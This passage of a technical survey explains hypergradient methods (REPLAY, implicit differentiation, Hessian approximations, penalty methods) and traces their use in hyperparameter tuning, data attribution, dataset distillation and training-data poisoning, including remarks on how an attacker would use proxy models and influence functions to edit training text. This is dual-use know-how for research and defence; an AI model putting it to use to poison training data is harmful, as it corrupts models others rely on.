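| REPLAY, $k = 4$ | 24 | 2 TB | 7 |
| REPLAY, $k = 16$ | 48 | 4 TB | 4 |
| REPLAY, $k = 64$ | 128 | 11 TB | 3 |
| Save every state | 4,096 | 344 TB | 1 |

Storage is no longer the main obstacle, because four terabytes fit on an ordinary server's disks and longer runs need little more. A run of about a million steps with $k = 16$ would need 80 states, or 6.7 TB, and six passes.

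Computing time is still an obstacle. The passes in the table only recreate the states. Differentiating through a step takes two to three times as many operations as the backward pass of ordinary training, and Engstrom and colleagues' implementation needs 32-bit arithmetic and cannot use the specialized software that speeds up ordinary training. In practice, computing one hypergradient takes three to five times as long as training the model. Each outer step needs a new hypergradient, so the 50 steps Engstrom and colleagues use to tune a learning-rate schedule would take as long as 150 to 250 training runs. This is easily manageable for a small image classifier but out of the question for the largest language models. Driss and colleagues call the full problem computationally infeasible at scale, so they also learn weights on a small proxy model and then use them to train a larger one.

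### Saving memory within each step

Working memory is a separate constraint. A training step already contains a gradient, so differentiating through it means taking the gradient of a gradient. Standard software does this by applying reverse mode twice. Reverse mode has to store the intermediate results of whatever it differentiates, which here include those of the first backward pass.

Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) introduce MixFlow-MG in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*. The method replaces the outer reverse pass within each step with a forward one. The recursion needs the product of a vector and the Hessian, the matrix of the training loss's second derivatives. Because the Hessian is symmetric, multiplying it by the vector from the left gives the same numbers as multiplying it from the right. Forward mode can compute the right-hand product without the stored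 results. The hypergradient stays exact, and the change takes a few lines of code.

For a transformer with 489 million parameters, the default method needed 180 GB of memory, but the GPU had only 80 GB. Mixed-mode differentiation alone reduced this only to 175 GB. Also saving each inner step's gradient, instead of recomputing it, reduced it to 55 GB. Across a wide range of tasks and model sizes, working memory fell by about 75 per cent in most configurations, and the typical time saving was 12 per cent.

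The benchmarks include models of up to 16 billion parameters, but they differentiate through at most eight training steps, and only two in the tests on the largest models. The method saves memory within each step but does not reduce the number of saved states. Even in those two-step tests, the memory saving was 10- to 25-fold without counting the saved states, but only four- to sixfold with them included. Kemaev and colleagues say their method can be combined with reversible learning or multi-level checkpointing, though their benchmarks include neither. Their results show that differentiating through one step of a large model's training is feasible, but fall far short of showing this for the whole training run.

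### Predicting the effect of removing data

Data attribution provides a direct test of whether exact hypergradients predict anything. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, use REPLAY to find the hypergradient for the weight of every training example, with all the weights at 1. This is the exact influence function. If $g_i$ is the entry for example $i$, then changing the weights to $w$ should change the score by about

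$$F(w) - F(\mathbf{1}) \approx \sum_i g_i\,(w_i - 1)$$

Removing an example means setting its weight to 0, which should change the score by $-g_i$. One hypergradient therefore predicts the score for every subset of the data.

To check the predictions, they removed a random 1 per cent of the training examples, retrained the model with all other random choices fixed, and measured its loss on a test example. They repeated this for many subsets and compared the rankings of the predicted and actual losses. For an image classifier, the rank correlation was 0.96 (1 would be perfect), while existing methods reached 0.25. For fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) later reported 0.91 for the same type of image classifier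 and 0.995 for fine-tuning a small language model.

The predictions get worse as more data is removed. In Chen and colleagues' image experiment, the correlation fell to 0.78 when they removed 5 per cent of the data. The ridge example is more extreme, because removing its second training example removes half of the data. The hypergradient predicts that this will raise the validation loss from 0.5 to 1.0, but retraining gives 1.39. The change is too large for a linear prediction to be accurate. To change the data substantially, an optimizer therefore has to take many small outer steps and recompute the hypergradient after each one.

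Each test example needs its own hypergradient, because each has its own loss. But the backward recursion is linear in its starting value $q_T$, so a single replay can start from any weighted sum of test losses and return the same weighted sum of their hypergradients. Chen and colleagues used this to estimate the influence of the training data on 500 test images from 50 replays. The correlation dropped from 0.91 to 0.34, so most of the detail about individual images was lost. The outer problem needs only one replay per outer step, because its objective is already a single number, even when that number is the average loss on 10,000 validation examples.

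### When the exact derivative is useless

An exact hypergradient can still be useless. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training routines, many of the hypergradient values were plus or minus infinity.

The backward recursion multiplies thousands of matrices together. In the ridge example, each matrix is the factor 0.6, so old contributions shrink toward zero. In a neural network, some of the factors can exceed 1 in size even though training itself remains stable. If a contribution grows by 2.2 per cent at each step, after 4,096 steps it exceeds the largest value a 32-bit floating-point number can hold.

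Maclaurin and colleagues had already seen a mild form of this when they plotted the final loss of a network trained for only 50 steps against the learning rate. The curve was smooth at low rates, but at high rates it became so jagged that the derivative at a single point, though correct, gave no indication of the loss's overall trend. They worked around this by starting with small learning rates and stopping the outer optimization when the hypergradient began to grow.

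Adam adds another problem because it divides each step by $\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is the running average of a parameter's squared gradients. The slope of $\sqrt{v}$ is $1/(2\sqrt{v})$, which grows without limit as $v$ approaches zero. Adam normally adds a small constant to the square root to avoid dividing by zero, but that leaves the slope unchanged. Engstrom and colleagues add another constant inside the root. At $10^{-7}$, the value they used for fine-tuning a language model, the slope cannot exceed about 1,600. They had to choose the value carefully because much larger constants made training less smooth again.

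### Metasmoothness

In optimization theory, a function $F$ is $\beta$-smooth at a point $z$ if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved:

$$\|\nabla F(z) - \nabla F(z')\| \le \beta\,\|z - z'\| \quad \text{for all } z'$$

A gradient step of size $1/\beta$ then lowers the function by at least $\|\nabla F(z)\|^2/2\beta$. When $\beta$ is huge, this step is so short that descent makes almost no progress. Checking the inequality for a training run would require trying every possible $z'$, and a failure could just as well come from a numerical error in the hypergradient as from the training routine. Engstrom and colleagues therefore designed a test that uses three ordinary training runs and no hypergradients.

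They pick a random direction $u$ and a small distance $\delta$, and train the model with outer variables $z$, $z + \delta u$ and $z + 2\delta u$, keeping all other random choices fixed. Call the resulting parameters $\theta^{(0)}$, $\theta^{(1)}$ and $\theta^{(2)}$. The test checks, for each parameter $j$, whether it moved the same way between the second and third runs as between the first and second. The score is an average over all parameters, weighted by how far each moved in total:

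$$\hat S = \frac{\sum_j d_j\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\theta^{(1)}_j - \theta^{(0)}_j\big)\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\theta^{(2)}_j - \theta^{(1)}_j\big)}{\sum_j d_j}, \qquad d_j = \big|\theta^{(2)}_j - \theta^{(0)}_j\big|$$

Suppose a model has two parameters. One rises by 0.3 and then by 0.2, while the other rises by 0.2 and then falls by 0.1. Their net changes are 0.5 and 0.1, and the second is subtracted because that parameter reversed direction, so the score is $(0.5 - 0.1)/0.6 \approx 0.67$. A score of 1 means that every parameter kept moving in the same direction. If training were so chaotic that the three models were unrelated, the score would average zero. The middle run's value for a parameter would lie between the other two a third of the time. Reversals would be twice as common but carry half the weight on average.

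Engstrom and colleagues tested a small image classifier, with changes to the pixels of 1,000 training images as the outer variables, and found that standard training routines were not metasmooth. The metasmoothness score rose when they made the network wider, scaled down the output of its last layer, and moved batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network, from after the nonlinear functions to before them. Batch size also affected the score, but the best scores were only about 0.5.

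The smoothest routines were nearly as accurate as the best ones, which were not always smooth. In the poisoning experiment, where Engstrom and colleagues also replaced max pooling with average pooling, the smooth classifier reached 92.0 per cent accuracy on clean data, compared with 92.8 per cent for its standard counterpart. The score also predicted how far they could raise the validation loss by following hypergradients, with smoother routines allowing larger increases.

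The test can miss problems, however, because it checks only one random direction from one starting point, whereas an optimizer moves in a carefully chosen direction and may end up far away. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that testing every direction and starting point would be better, but say the shortcut works in practice. Their evidence comes mostly from small image classifiers. For language models, they used the score to choose the learning rate and Adam's extra constant.

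Attackers cannot make the victim's training smooth, so their proxy model may have to differ from the victim's in this respect too.

Finding a smooth routine can take a lot of trial and error. A simpler workaround from Ilyas and Engstrom is to train normally for a few hundred steps and start differentiating from there. They found this was enough to make training smooth, but the hypergradient leaves out the effect of the data used in those first steps.

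## Differentiating at the end of training

The gradient of the training loss is zero at a minimum, and when a small change to the data or hyperparameters moves the minimum, the gradient is zero at the new one too. Implicit differentiation uses this fact to compute the hypergradient from the finished model, without the earlier optimizer states. Its memory use therefore does not grow with the length of the training run, whereas unrolling's does.

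### The implicit hypergradient

If training always reaches a minimum, then $\nabla_\theta L(A(z), z) = 0$ for every $z$. Differentiating this equation with respect to $z$ gives

$$H\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial z} + M = 0, \qquad H = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial\theta^{\top}}, \quad M = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial z^{\top}}$$

$M$ contains the mixed derivatives, which measure how much the training gradient changes when $z$ changes and the parameters stay where they are. $H$ is the Hessian, or curvature matrix, and $H\,\partial A/\partial z$ is the change in the gradient that comes from the parameters' response. The two changes must cancel to keep the gradient at zero. Solving for $\partial A/\partial z$ and substituting it into the general formula for the hypergradient gives

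$$\nabla F(z) = \nabla_z \varphi - M^{\top} v, \qquad \text{where } Hv = \nabla_\theta \varphi$$

The vector $v = H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\varphi$ is the inverse-Hessian-vector product. Each entry is how much the score falls per unit added to one parameter's training gradient. Because $v$ does not depend on which outer variables $z$ contains, one solve is enough whether there is one hyperparameter or millions.

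In the ridge example, the training gradient is $(\theta-1)+(\theta-3)+2\theta$, so the curvature is 4. The derivative of the validation loss is $-1$, so $4v = -1$ and $v = -0.25$. Raising the second label by one lowers the training gradient by one, so $M = -1$ and the hypergradient is $-(-1)(-0.25) = -0.25$. For the penalty, $M = \theta = 1$ and the hypergradient is $+0.25$. For the second example's weight, $M = \theta - 3 = -2$ and the hypergradient is $-0.5$. All three match the values found earlier by differentiating the exact solution.

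As *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (2019) points out, the formula depends only on where training ends, so any optimizer can do the training. *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud, 2019) used the formula to tune a small language model's hyperparameters during training. Without tuning, the model's test perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 71.9. Tuning seven regularization settings lowered it to 66.4. Tuning about 1.7 million settings, most of which applied to a single weight or activation, lowered it to 66.1 in the same amount of time.

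When there are many outer variables, they can overfit the validation set just as parameters can overfit the training set. Lorraine and colleagues tuned a separate penalty for each of an image classifier's 50 million parameters and reached 100 per cent accuracy on 50 validation images, but much lower accuracy on test images. They recommend using a larger validation set when there are many hyperparameters, then retraining on all the data.

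### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the loss has second derivatives there, and that the Hessian is invertible. With deep networks, training usually doesn't reach a minimum and the Hessian usually isn't invertible.

Training to an exact minimum takes too much computation, so practitioners apply the formula to whatever parameters they have. After five steps of the ridge example, $\theta$ is 0.922 and the formula gives $-0.269$ for the second label. The exact hypergradient is $-0.248$ for the five-step run and $-0.25$ for the fully trained model, so the formula is off by about 8 per cent in either case. In a neural network, the curvature also changes during training, and checking the error requires a much larger computation.

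The Hessian of the training loss is not invertible when a network has more parameters than the data can determine. The parameters can then move in some directions without changing the training loss, so the curvature in those directions is zero and the formula would divide by zero. The standard remedy is damping, which adds a small number $\epsilon$ to the curvature in every direction. This makes the equation solvable but changes the answer. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) shows that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty for moving away from the current parameters.

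Implicit differentiation cannot tune a learning rate even when all three assumptions hold. The training loss does not contain the learning rate, so $M$ and the hypergradient are both zero. Zero is correct for the idealized problem. In the ridge example, any step size below 0.5 eventually leads to $\theta = 1$. But after five steps of size 0.1, the unrolled hypergradient for the step size is $-2.8$, so larger steps would help. Tuning the optimizer's settings therefore requires unrolling or a method that doesn't use hypergradients.

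### Approximating the inverse-Hessian-vector product

BERT-base, a small language model by current standards, has 110 million parameters, so its Hessian has about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ entries. This matrix is too large to store, let alone invert, so the usual solvers build up $v$ from a series of Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as much compute as a gradient.

**Conjugate gradient** solves $Hv = b$ by minimizing $\tfrac12 v^{\top}Hv - b^{\top}v$, which is smallest at the solution. Each iteration uses one Hessian-vector product and searches along a new direction chosen not to undo earlier progress. Without rounding errors, it would finish in at most as many iterations as there are parameters, but for a large network people stop after a handful. Its convergence guarantee requires that no direction have negative curvature, but a partly trained network can easily have such directions.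 Small batches make this problem worse by adding noise to the curvature.

**The Neumann series** replaces the inverse with a sum:

$$H^{-1} = \eta\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}(I - \eta H)^j$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and a curvature of 4, the terms are 0.1, 0.06, 0.036 and so on, which add up to 0.25. These are the same contributions that unrolling produced for the second label, one for each step back from the end. Lorraine and colleagues prove that, in general, the first $K$ terms give the same result as unrolling $K$ steps of gradient descent that start at the minimum. The series needs less memory than unrolling because it uses the final parameters for every term. Without the scaling by $\eta$, which is the same as setting $\eta = 1$, the terms in the ridge example would be 1, $-3$, 9, $-27$ and so on, and the series would diverge.

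Truncating the series, like truncating an unrolled run, misses most of the model's response in flat directions. Vicol and colleagues note that truncating after $K$ terms acts much like damping with $\epsilon = 1/(\eta K)$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and five terms, $\epsilon$ is 2, which is far larger than a curvature of 0.04 but smaller than one of 4.

**The identity approximation** ignores curvature and sets $v = \nabla_\theta\varphi$. In the ridge example, this makes every hypergradient four times too large, which a smaller outer step would correct. With more parameters, it can also get the sign wrong. Suppose two parameters have curvatures of 4 and 0.04, and the validation gradient is 1 for both. The correct $v$ is (0.25, 25), but the approximation gives (1, 1). For an outer variable with mixed derivatives of 1 and $-0.5$, the correct hypergradient is $+12.25$ and the approximate one is $-0.5$.

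Even so, it often works well enough in practice. Lorraine and colleagues trained an image classifier on images varied by a second network, whose 6,659 parameters they tuned on validation data. Test accuracy was 92.6 per cent without tuning, 94.1 per cent with the identity, and 94.6 per cent with three Neumann terms. Conjugate gradient was unstable and did no better than the identity.

*Making Scalable Meta Learning Practical* (Choe, Mehta et al., 2023) introduced the best-known algorithm of this type, SAMA, which is designed for models trained with Adam. SAMA computes hypergradients after only a few training steps, when the choice of optimizer affects the result, as it would not at an exact minimum. It therefore multiplies each entry of $\nabla_\theta\varphi$ by the rate at which Adam's next update changes with that parameter's gradient. To avoid second derivatives in $M^{\top}v$ as well,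 it moves the parameters slightly in the direction of $v$ and in the opposite direction, and compares the training loss's gradient with respect to $z$ at the two points.

Choe and colleagues tested these choices by learning weights for noisily labelled news articles while fine-tuning BERT-base. Accuracy was 85.8 per cent without weights, 86.8 per cent with conjugate gradient, and 86.6 per cent with the identity alone. Adding the correction for Adam raised it to 89.1 per cent. SAMA also ran about twice as fast as conjugate gradient and used half the memory. On restaurant and business reviews, learning weights lowered accuracy from 84.3 to 81.0 per cent without the correction, but raised it to 93.6 per cent with the correction. In these experiments, the mismatch with the optimizer did more harm than the missing curvature. Choe and colleagues ran conjugate gradient without the correction, so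 their results don't show whether curvature would have helped further once the mismatch was gone.

**KFAC**, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, keeps some of the curvature with a moderate amount of computation. It ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's curvature with two small matrices. $C$ averages the products of the layer's inputs with each other, and $B$ does the same for the gradients at the layer's outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix has $10^{12}$ entries, while the two factors have $2 \times 10^6$ between them. KFAC only needs to invert each factor separately. If $V$ is the layer's part of the validation gradient, arranged in the shape of its weight matrix, then the layer's part of the solution is $B^{-1}VC^{-1}$. This needs no iteration, but it assumes that one can average the inputs and the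 gradients separately, which is only roughly true in a deep network.

Liao and colleagues compared the approximations on a linear regression problem small enough for them to invert the Hessian exactly. They kept 100 training examples and increased the number of parameters from 10 to 500. The table gives the error of each approximate inverse relative to the exact inverse, after rescaling each approximation by its best-fitting constant.

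| Approximation | 10 parameters | 100 parameters | 500 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 17% | 39% | 49% |
| Neumann, 3 terms | 11% | 25% | 80% |
| Neumann, 50 terms | 0.01% | 0.56% | 14% |
| Conjugate gradient, 3 iterations | 0.11% | 7.5% | 30% |
| Conjugate gradient, 10 iterations | 0.06% | 0.09% | 7.8% |
| KFAC | 0.76% | 0.76% | 0.76% |

With 500 parameters and 100 examples, at least 400 directions are flat, and every method except KFAC does badly. Using three Neumann terms is then worse than ignoring curvature. But the test favors KFAC, because its formula is exact for linear regression with squared error. Ten iterations of conjugate gradient beat KFAC on the two smaller problems.

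The advantage is smaller on deep networks, which are a fairer test. Liao and colleagues repeated an experiment by Choe and colleagues that trains a language model on classification and an auxiliary text-prediction task, with learned weights for the auxiliary examples. Over four datasets, KFAC's scores ranged from 0.05 points below SAMA's to 1.3 points above. Liao and colleagues also found that KFAC did better than conjugate gradient in their experiments on cleaning mislabeled data and on poisoning.

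### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. It is the implicit formula with the example weights as outer variables, and one evaluates it only once, at the finished model. The column of $M$ for example $i$ is the gradient of that example's loss $\ell_i$, so the effect of its weight on the score is

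$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_i} = -\nabla_\theta \ell_i(\theta)^{\top} v$$

Once $v$ is known, each additional training example takes one gradient and one dot product. MAGIC replays the training run instead, so it does not require training to have reached a minimum.

Finding which examples produced a particular output takes only one solve, while optimizing the data takes one at every outer step. This difference in computation explains why researchers used KFAC to compute influence functions for large language models before Liao and colleagues adapted it to bilevel problems. An attacker can also use influence functions to decide which training text to edit.

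### Replacing the linear solve with more training

Penalty methods avoid second derivatives by training a second copy of the model. They start from the gap between the training loss at $\theta$ and the lowest loss that any parameters could reach. The gap is zero only when $\theta$ is itself a minimum, so one can minimize the score $\varphi$ over $z$ and $\theta$ together while keeping the gap close to zero:

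$$\min_{z,\theta}\ \varphi(z,\theta) + \rho\,\big[L(\theta,z) - L(u,z)\big], \qquad u \in \arg\min_{\theta'} L(\theta', z)$$

The best $u$ changes with $z$, which looks like the original difficulty again. But at a minimum, a small movement of $u$ leaves the training loss unchanged, so its contribution to the derivative vanishes. The gradient with respect to $z$ is then

$$\nabla_z\varphi(z,\theta) + \rho\,\big[\nabla_z L(\theta,z) - \nabla_z L(u,z)\big]$$

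The method uses only ordinary gradients. It trains one copy of the model, $u$, on the training loss and another, $\theta$, on the training and validation losses together.

In the ridge example, $u$ ends at 1 and $\theta$ at $1 + 1/(1+4\rho)$, pulled slightly towards the validation label. The estimated hypergradient for the second label is $-\rho/(1+4\rho)$. This is $-0.2$ for $\rho = 1$, $-0.244$ for $\rho = 10$ and $-0.2494$ for $\rho = 100$, approaching the exact value of $-0.25$. The distance between the copies, multiplied by $\rho$, approaches 0.25, which is $v$ with its sign reversed, so training the second copy replaces the linear solver.

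In *BOME! Bilevel Optimization Made Easy*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a simple algorithm. BOME takes ten gradient steps to estimate $u$, then updates $z$ and $\theta$ together. At every outer step, it resets $\rho$ to a value just large enough that the update also shrinks the gap. *A Fully First-Order Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2023) extended the approach to noisy gradients from small batches. Its method is designed to keep each step's computation low enough for large models, rather than to match the convergence rates of methods that use second derivatives.

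*Near-Optimal Nonconvex-Strongly-Convex Bilevel Optimization with Fully First-Order Oracles* (2023) needs $\rho$ on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ to bring the outer gradient down to a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, but a large $\rho$ also amplifies noise. At $\rho = 100$, the two ridge models differ by only 0.0025, and the method multiplies any noise in that difference by 100.

The guarantees also rest on assumptions that neural networks do not meet. Most require the training loss to curve upwards by some minimum amount in every direction. *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026) drops this requirement, even for inner problems in which one set of variables minimizes a loss while another maximizes it. But it still assumes that the loss is convex in the minimizing variables, and a deep network's loss is not convex.

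Researchers have applied penalty methods to much larger models than the theory covers. *ScaleBiO* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used one to choose training data for Qwen-2.5-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, on eight H100 GPUs. The largest model used with the earlier bilevel methods it lists had 1.5 billion. ScaleBiO updates $u$, $\theta$ and $z$ by one step each in turn, and saves memory by changing only a random block of parameters at a time.

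The task was to mix ten public datasets into 20,000 examples for fine-tuning on mathematics. The fine-tuned model solved 78.1 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with equal weights and 87.1 per cent with ScaleBiO's weights. On the harder MATH benchmark, the score rose from 54.0 to 59.8 per cent. Equal weighting was the only comparison at this model size, because the two rival selection methods ran out of memory. On models of seven to nine billion parameters, where those methods ran, ScaleBiO beat the better of them by 1.5 to 2.5 points on GSM8K.

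ScaleBiO is further from large-scale poisoning than its number of parameters suggests, because it had only ten outer variables, one for each dataset. An attacker who optimizes individual examples may have thousands or millions. The formula allows this, since $\nabla_z L$ is as easy to compute for the content of an example as for its weight. But Pan and colleagues did not try it, and results with ten weights are little evidence of how well the noisy difference between two models would guide so many variables. They also did not test pre-training. Their weights carried over from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion one, with a small gain over equal weighting, but the best weights varied greatly between model families, so someone who optimizes data on a proxy model would want one from the same family as the target.

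### When many models fit the data

When many parameter settings fit the training data equally well, the validation score depends on which one training reaches. Suppose a model has two parameters, and its only training example requires that they add up to 2. Gradient descent changes both by the same amount, so it reaches (1, 1) from (0, 0) and (3, −1) from (2, −2), with zero training loss in both cases. If the model's prediction on the validation example equals the first parameter, the first solution predicts 1 and the second predicts 3. Ye and colleagues handle this case by defining the solution as the minimum that gradient descent reaches from the current parameters, which makes the dependence on the starting point explicit.

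The hypergradient has the same ambiguity, because the equation $H\,\partial A/\partial z + M = 0$ then has many solutions. Vicol and colleagues take the smallest one as the exact answer.

The outer problem can have many solutions too, and the approximation affects which one the optimizer finds. Vicol and colleagues learned 13 training labels so that a regression curve fitted to them would pass through one given point. Every approximation they tried could solve this, but shorter Neumann series produced larger labels. For quadratic losses, they prove that exact hypergradients with full retraining find the solution closest to the starting data. If something similar held for neural networks, better hypergradients would let a poisoner do the same damage with smaller changes to the data.

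A more serious problem comes from warm starts, which continue training from the current parameters after each change to $z$. Most large-scale work uses them because a cold start, which retrains from the same initial parameters after every outer step, is slow. Both give the same result if the inner problem has a single minimum and every round of training reaches it, as in ridge regression. For an overparameterized network, they can give very different results.

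Vicol and colleagues demonstrated this with three classes of points that formed concentric rings in a plane. They distilled the rings into three synthetic points, one per class, while training a small network on those points. They alternated one training step with one update of the points, using hypergradients from a single unrolled step. The resulting network separated the rings well, although three points can hardly describe three rings. The points had traced out their classes during training, and the network had retained what it learned at each position. A new network trained from scratch on the final points classified those three points correctly but the rings badly.

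They repeated the experiment with only two points, whose class labels could also change. The warm-started network still learned all three classes, because one of the points switched classes partway through. Again, a new network trained on the final two points did poorly. In a simpler version with two rings, they also retrained on the pairs of points from intermediate stages, and none of those pairs was enough either. The network had absorbed the information about the rings during training, and the distilled data did not contain it.

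The difference can be large in experiments with handwritten digits. The table gives accuracy on the original images after they are distilled into one or ten synthetic images with learned labels.

| Training method | One synthetic image | Ten synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 30.7% | 89.1% |
| Warm start | 90.8% | 97.5% |
| Warm start, then a new model trained on the final images | 12.9% | 17.1% |

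Random guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time, so the warm-started images were almost useless for training a new model. The same happened when the outer variables were the parameters of a network that transformed the training images. Validation accuracy fell from 92.8 per cent to 9.2 per cent after retraining.

A model builder who wants one good model can keep the warm-started one if it is accurate on fresh test data. People who distill or poison data for others to train on have to test their examples on models trained from scratch, because the score during a warm-started optimization may reflect what the proxy model retained from earlier training rather than the effect of training on the final data.

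## From hyperparameter tuning to poisons and distilled data

Researchers derived the implicit hypergradient at least twice, first to tune hyperparameters and later to attack classifiers. For several years, the two groups appear not to have used each other's work.

### Two separate beginnings

The work on hyperparameters came first, and is usually traced to Yoshua Bengio's *Gradient-Based Optimization of Hyperparameters* (2000) and papers by Jan Larsen and colleagues from the late 1990s. As Maclaurin and colleagues explain, these researchers showed that the gradient for a regularization penalty has a closed form once training has converged exactly to a minimum. The early methods computed the inverse of the curvature matrix explicitly, which is possible only for small models.

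*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) derived the same kind of formula for an attack. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Only the examples on the margin or on the wrong side of it determine the boundary. The attacker adds one example to the training set and moves it to raise the loss on a validation set. After each small move, the examples that were exactly on the margin must still be on it, and this condition gives a linear system for the change in the trained model. The formula holds only while no example joins or leaves the margin, so the attack takes many small steps.

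They took this reasoning from a 2001 method for updating a support vector machine as new examples arrive. They cite no work on hyperparameter gradients, not even a 2002 paper that computed them for support vector machines. They may have read that paper without citing it, but they more likely reached the idea independently, since their derivation has a different source.

Biggio and colleagues trained a classifier on only 100 images of two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. They then copied an image of one digit, labelled it as the other and optimized its 784 pixels. In the runs they show, adding this one example raised the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. The mislabelled copy raised it much less before its pixels were optimized.

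### Training images as hyperparameters

Domke (2012), in *Generic Methods for Optimization-Based Modeling*, removed the need to find the exact minimum of the inner problem, which in his case was prediction rather than training. An energy model assigns a number to every possible output, such as a cleaned-up version of a noisy photograph, and predicts the output with the lowest number. Finding that output accurately is slow, so Domke stopped the search after a fixed number of steps and differentiated backward through them. He derived the recursion for three common optimizers and tested it on removing noise from images and labelling their contents.

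Maclaurin and colleagues describe this as the work closest to their own. They kept the backward recursion but made neural network training the inner problem. Domke had stored every intermediate state, but their reversible arithmetic made this unnecessary. Common methods at the time could tune 10 to 20 settings. With hypergradients, Maclaurin and colleagues tuned 800 learning rates for a small network and, in another experiment, 7,840 separate penalties for a linear digit classifier.

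They also observed that the training data are another set of hyperparameters. They started with ten blank images with fixed labels 0 to 9 and optimized every pixel so that a model trained on these images would do well on 10,000 real digits. Some of the optimized pixel values were negative, which does not occur in the dataset's real images. This was a proof of concept, and they gave no accuracy for the resulting model. REPLAY has since made exact hypergradients practical for longer runs and for other optimizers.

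Three years earlier, Biggio and colleagues had optimized the pixels of a training image from the same collection of handwritten digits. Maclaurin and colleagues neither cite them nor mention attacks, so they probably came up with this idea independently, too.

### Poisoning a neural network

*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) brings the two lines of work together. Other researchers had by then extended the 2012 attack to ridge regression and similar models with convex training losses. But the implicit formula didn't suit neural networks, so Muñoz-González and colleagues adopted the backward recursion, which they credit to Domke and to Maclaurin and colleagues.

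The recursion needed little change. The attacker differentiates through a shortened training run of 60 to 200 steps. Muñoz-González and colleagues also extended poisoning from two classes to many, which lets an attacker choose between causing any errors and causing specific ones, such as classifying an 8 as a 3.

Their way of recovering earlier states is less exact than the one they borrowed. It reverses plain gradient descent by adding back the gradient at the later parameters, whereas the forward step used the gradient at the earlier ones. In the ridge example, five such steps back from $\theta = 0.922$ reach 0.58 instead of the starting value of 0. In general, the resulting hypergradient is only approximate.

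The attack worked on small models. Against spam filters trained on only 100 emails, an attacker who controlled 15 per cent of the training data could raise the error rate to as much as 30 per cent for linear classifiers and 25 per cent for a network with ten hidden units.

The attack barely worked on a larger image network with more than 450,000 parameters. Adding ten poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones caused a small, statistically insignificant rise in the network's error. The same attack on a linear classifier raised its error from 2 to 4.3 per cent. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that deep networks may be more resilient to poisoning, but they call the evidence preliminary. A poor hypergradient could also explain the result. Engstrom and colleagues have since carried out this kind of attack with exact hypergradients.

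### Learning which examples to trust

Maclaurin and colleagues had mentioned that hypergradients could also be used to weight training data. Franceschi and colleagues did this in a 2017 experiment that became the data hyper-cleaning benchmark. They used the same backward recursion but stored the training states instead of recovering them by reversing the run. Storing the states is easy for a linear classifier with fewer than 8,000 parameters.

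Franceschi and colleagues used 5,000 training digits, half of them mislabelled, and 5,000 correctly labelled digits for validation. They had to limit the sum of the example weights to push the weights of bad examples to zero. They then discarded every example whose weight reached zero and retrained on the remaining examples and the validation set. The method could identify the corrupted examples, and its success did not depend much on the exact limit. They acknowledge that the setup is not necessarily realistic. Few people who can't check their training labels would have an equally large set of checked ones.

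*Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng et al., 2018) connects example weighting to meta-learning, where researchers already used the validation loss as the outer objective. Some existing weighting rules gave more weight to examples the model got wrong, because it had the most to learn from them, while others gave these examples less weight because they might be mislabelled. A validation loss offers a way to decide between the two.

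To make this practical for deep networks, Ren and colleagues shortened the calculation drastically. Lorraine and colleagues class their method as unrolling a single training step. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the one-step hypergradient for the weight of example $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\,\nabla_\theta \ell_i(\theta)^{\top}\nabla_\theta\varphi(\theta)$$

An example therefore gains weight if a training step on it would lower the validation loss. This estimate requires no stored states but is prone to short-horizon bias. SAMA later improved on such estimates by correcting for the optimizer.

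### Distilled images and a one-step attack

Wang and colleagues cite Maclaurin and colleagues' learned images but say the earlier work only slightly touched on the idea. Their main inspiration was network distillation, which transfers what several trained networks have learned to a single compact one. They kept the network as it was and compressed the data instead. They computed the derivatives with the same backward recursion as Maclaurin and colleagues, over training runs of at most a few dozen steps.

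Wang and colleagues' main change was to average the objective over many random initializations of the network, because images optimized for one set of initial parameters work badly with others. Maclaurin and colleagues had taken a similar precaution when they tuned learning rates, using new initial parameters and new batches for every hypergradient.

In a larger experiment, Wang and colleagues distilled CIFAR-10, a standard training set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten categories, into 100 images with 307,200 pixel values in total. A network trained on these images reached 54 per cent accuracy if its initial parameters were known in advance and 37 per cent if they were random. A randomly initialized network trained on well-chosen sets of 100 real images reached 23 per cent, and training on the full dataset gave about 80 per cent.

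Distillation worked better when the network had already learned from other data. Wang and colleagues adapted AlexNet, an image classifier pre-trained on a large photograph collection, to a new dataset using one distilled image per category. AlexNet reached 70.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.6 per cent after fine-tuning on the whole dataset and 19.4 per cent with the same number of random real images. The distilled images were made for AlexNet's exact parameters, which is realistic when a developer has published them.

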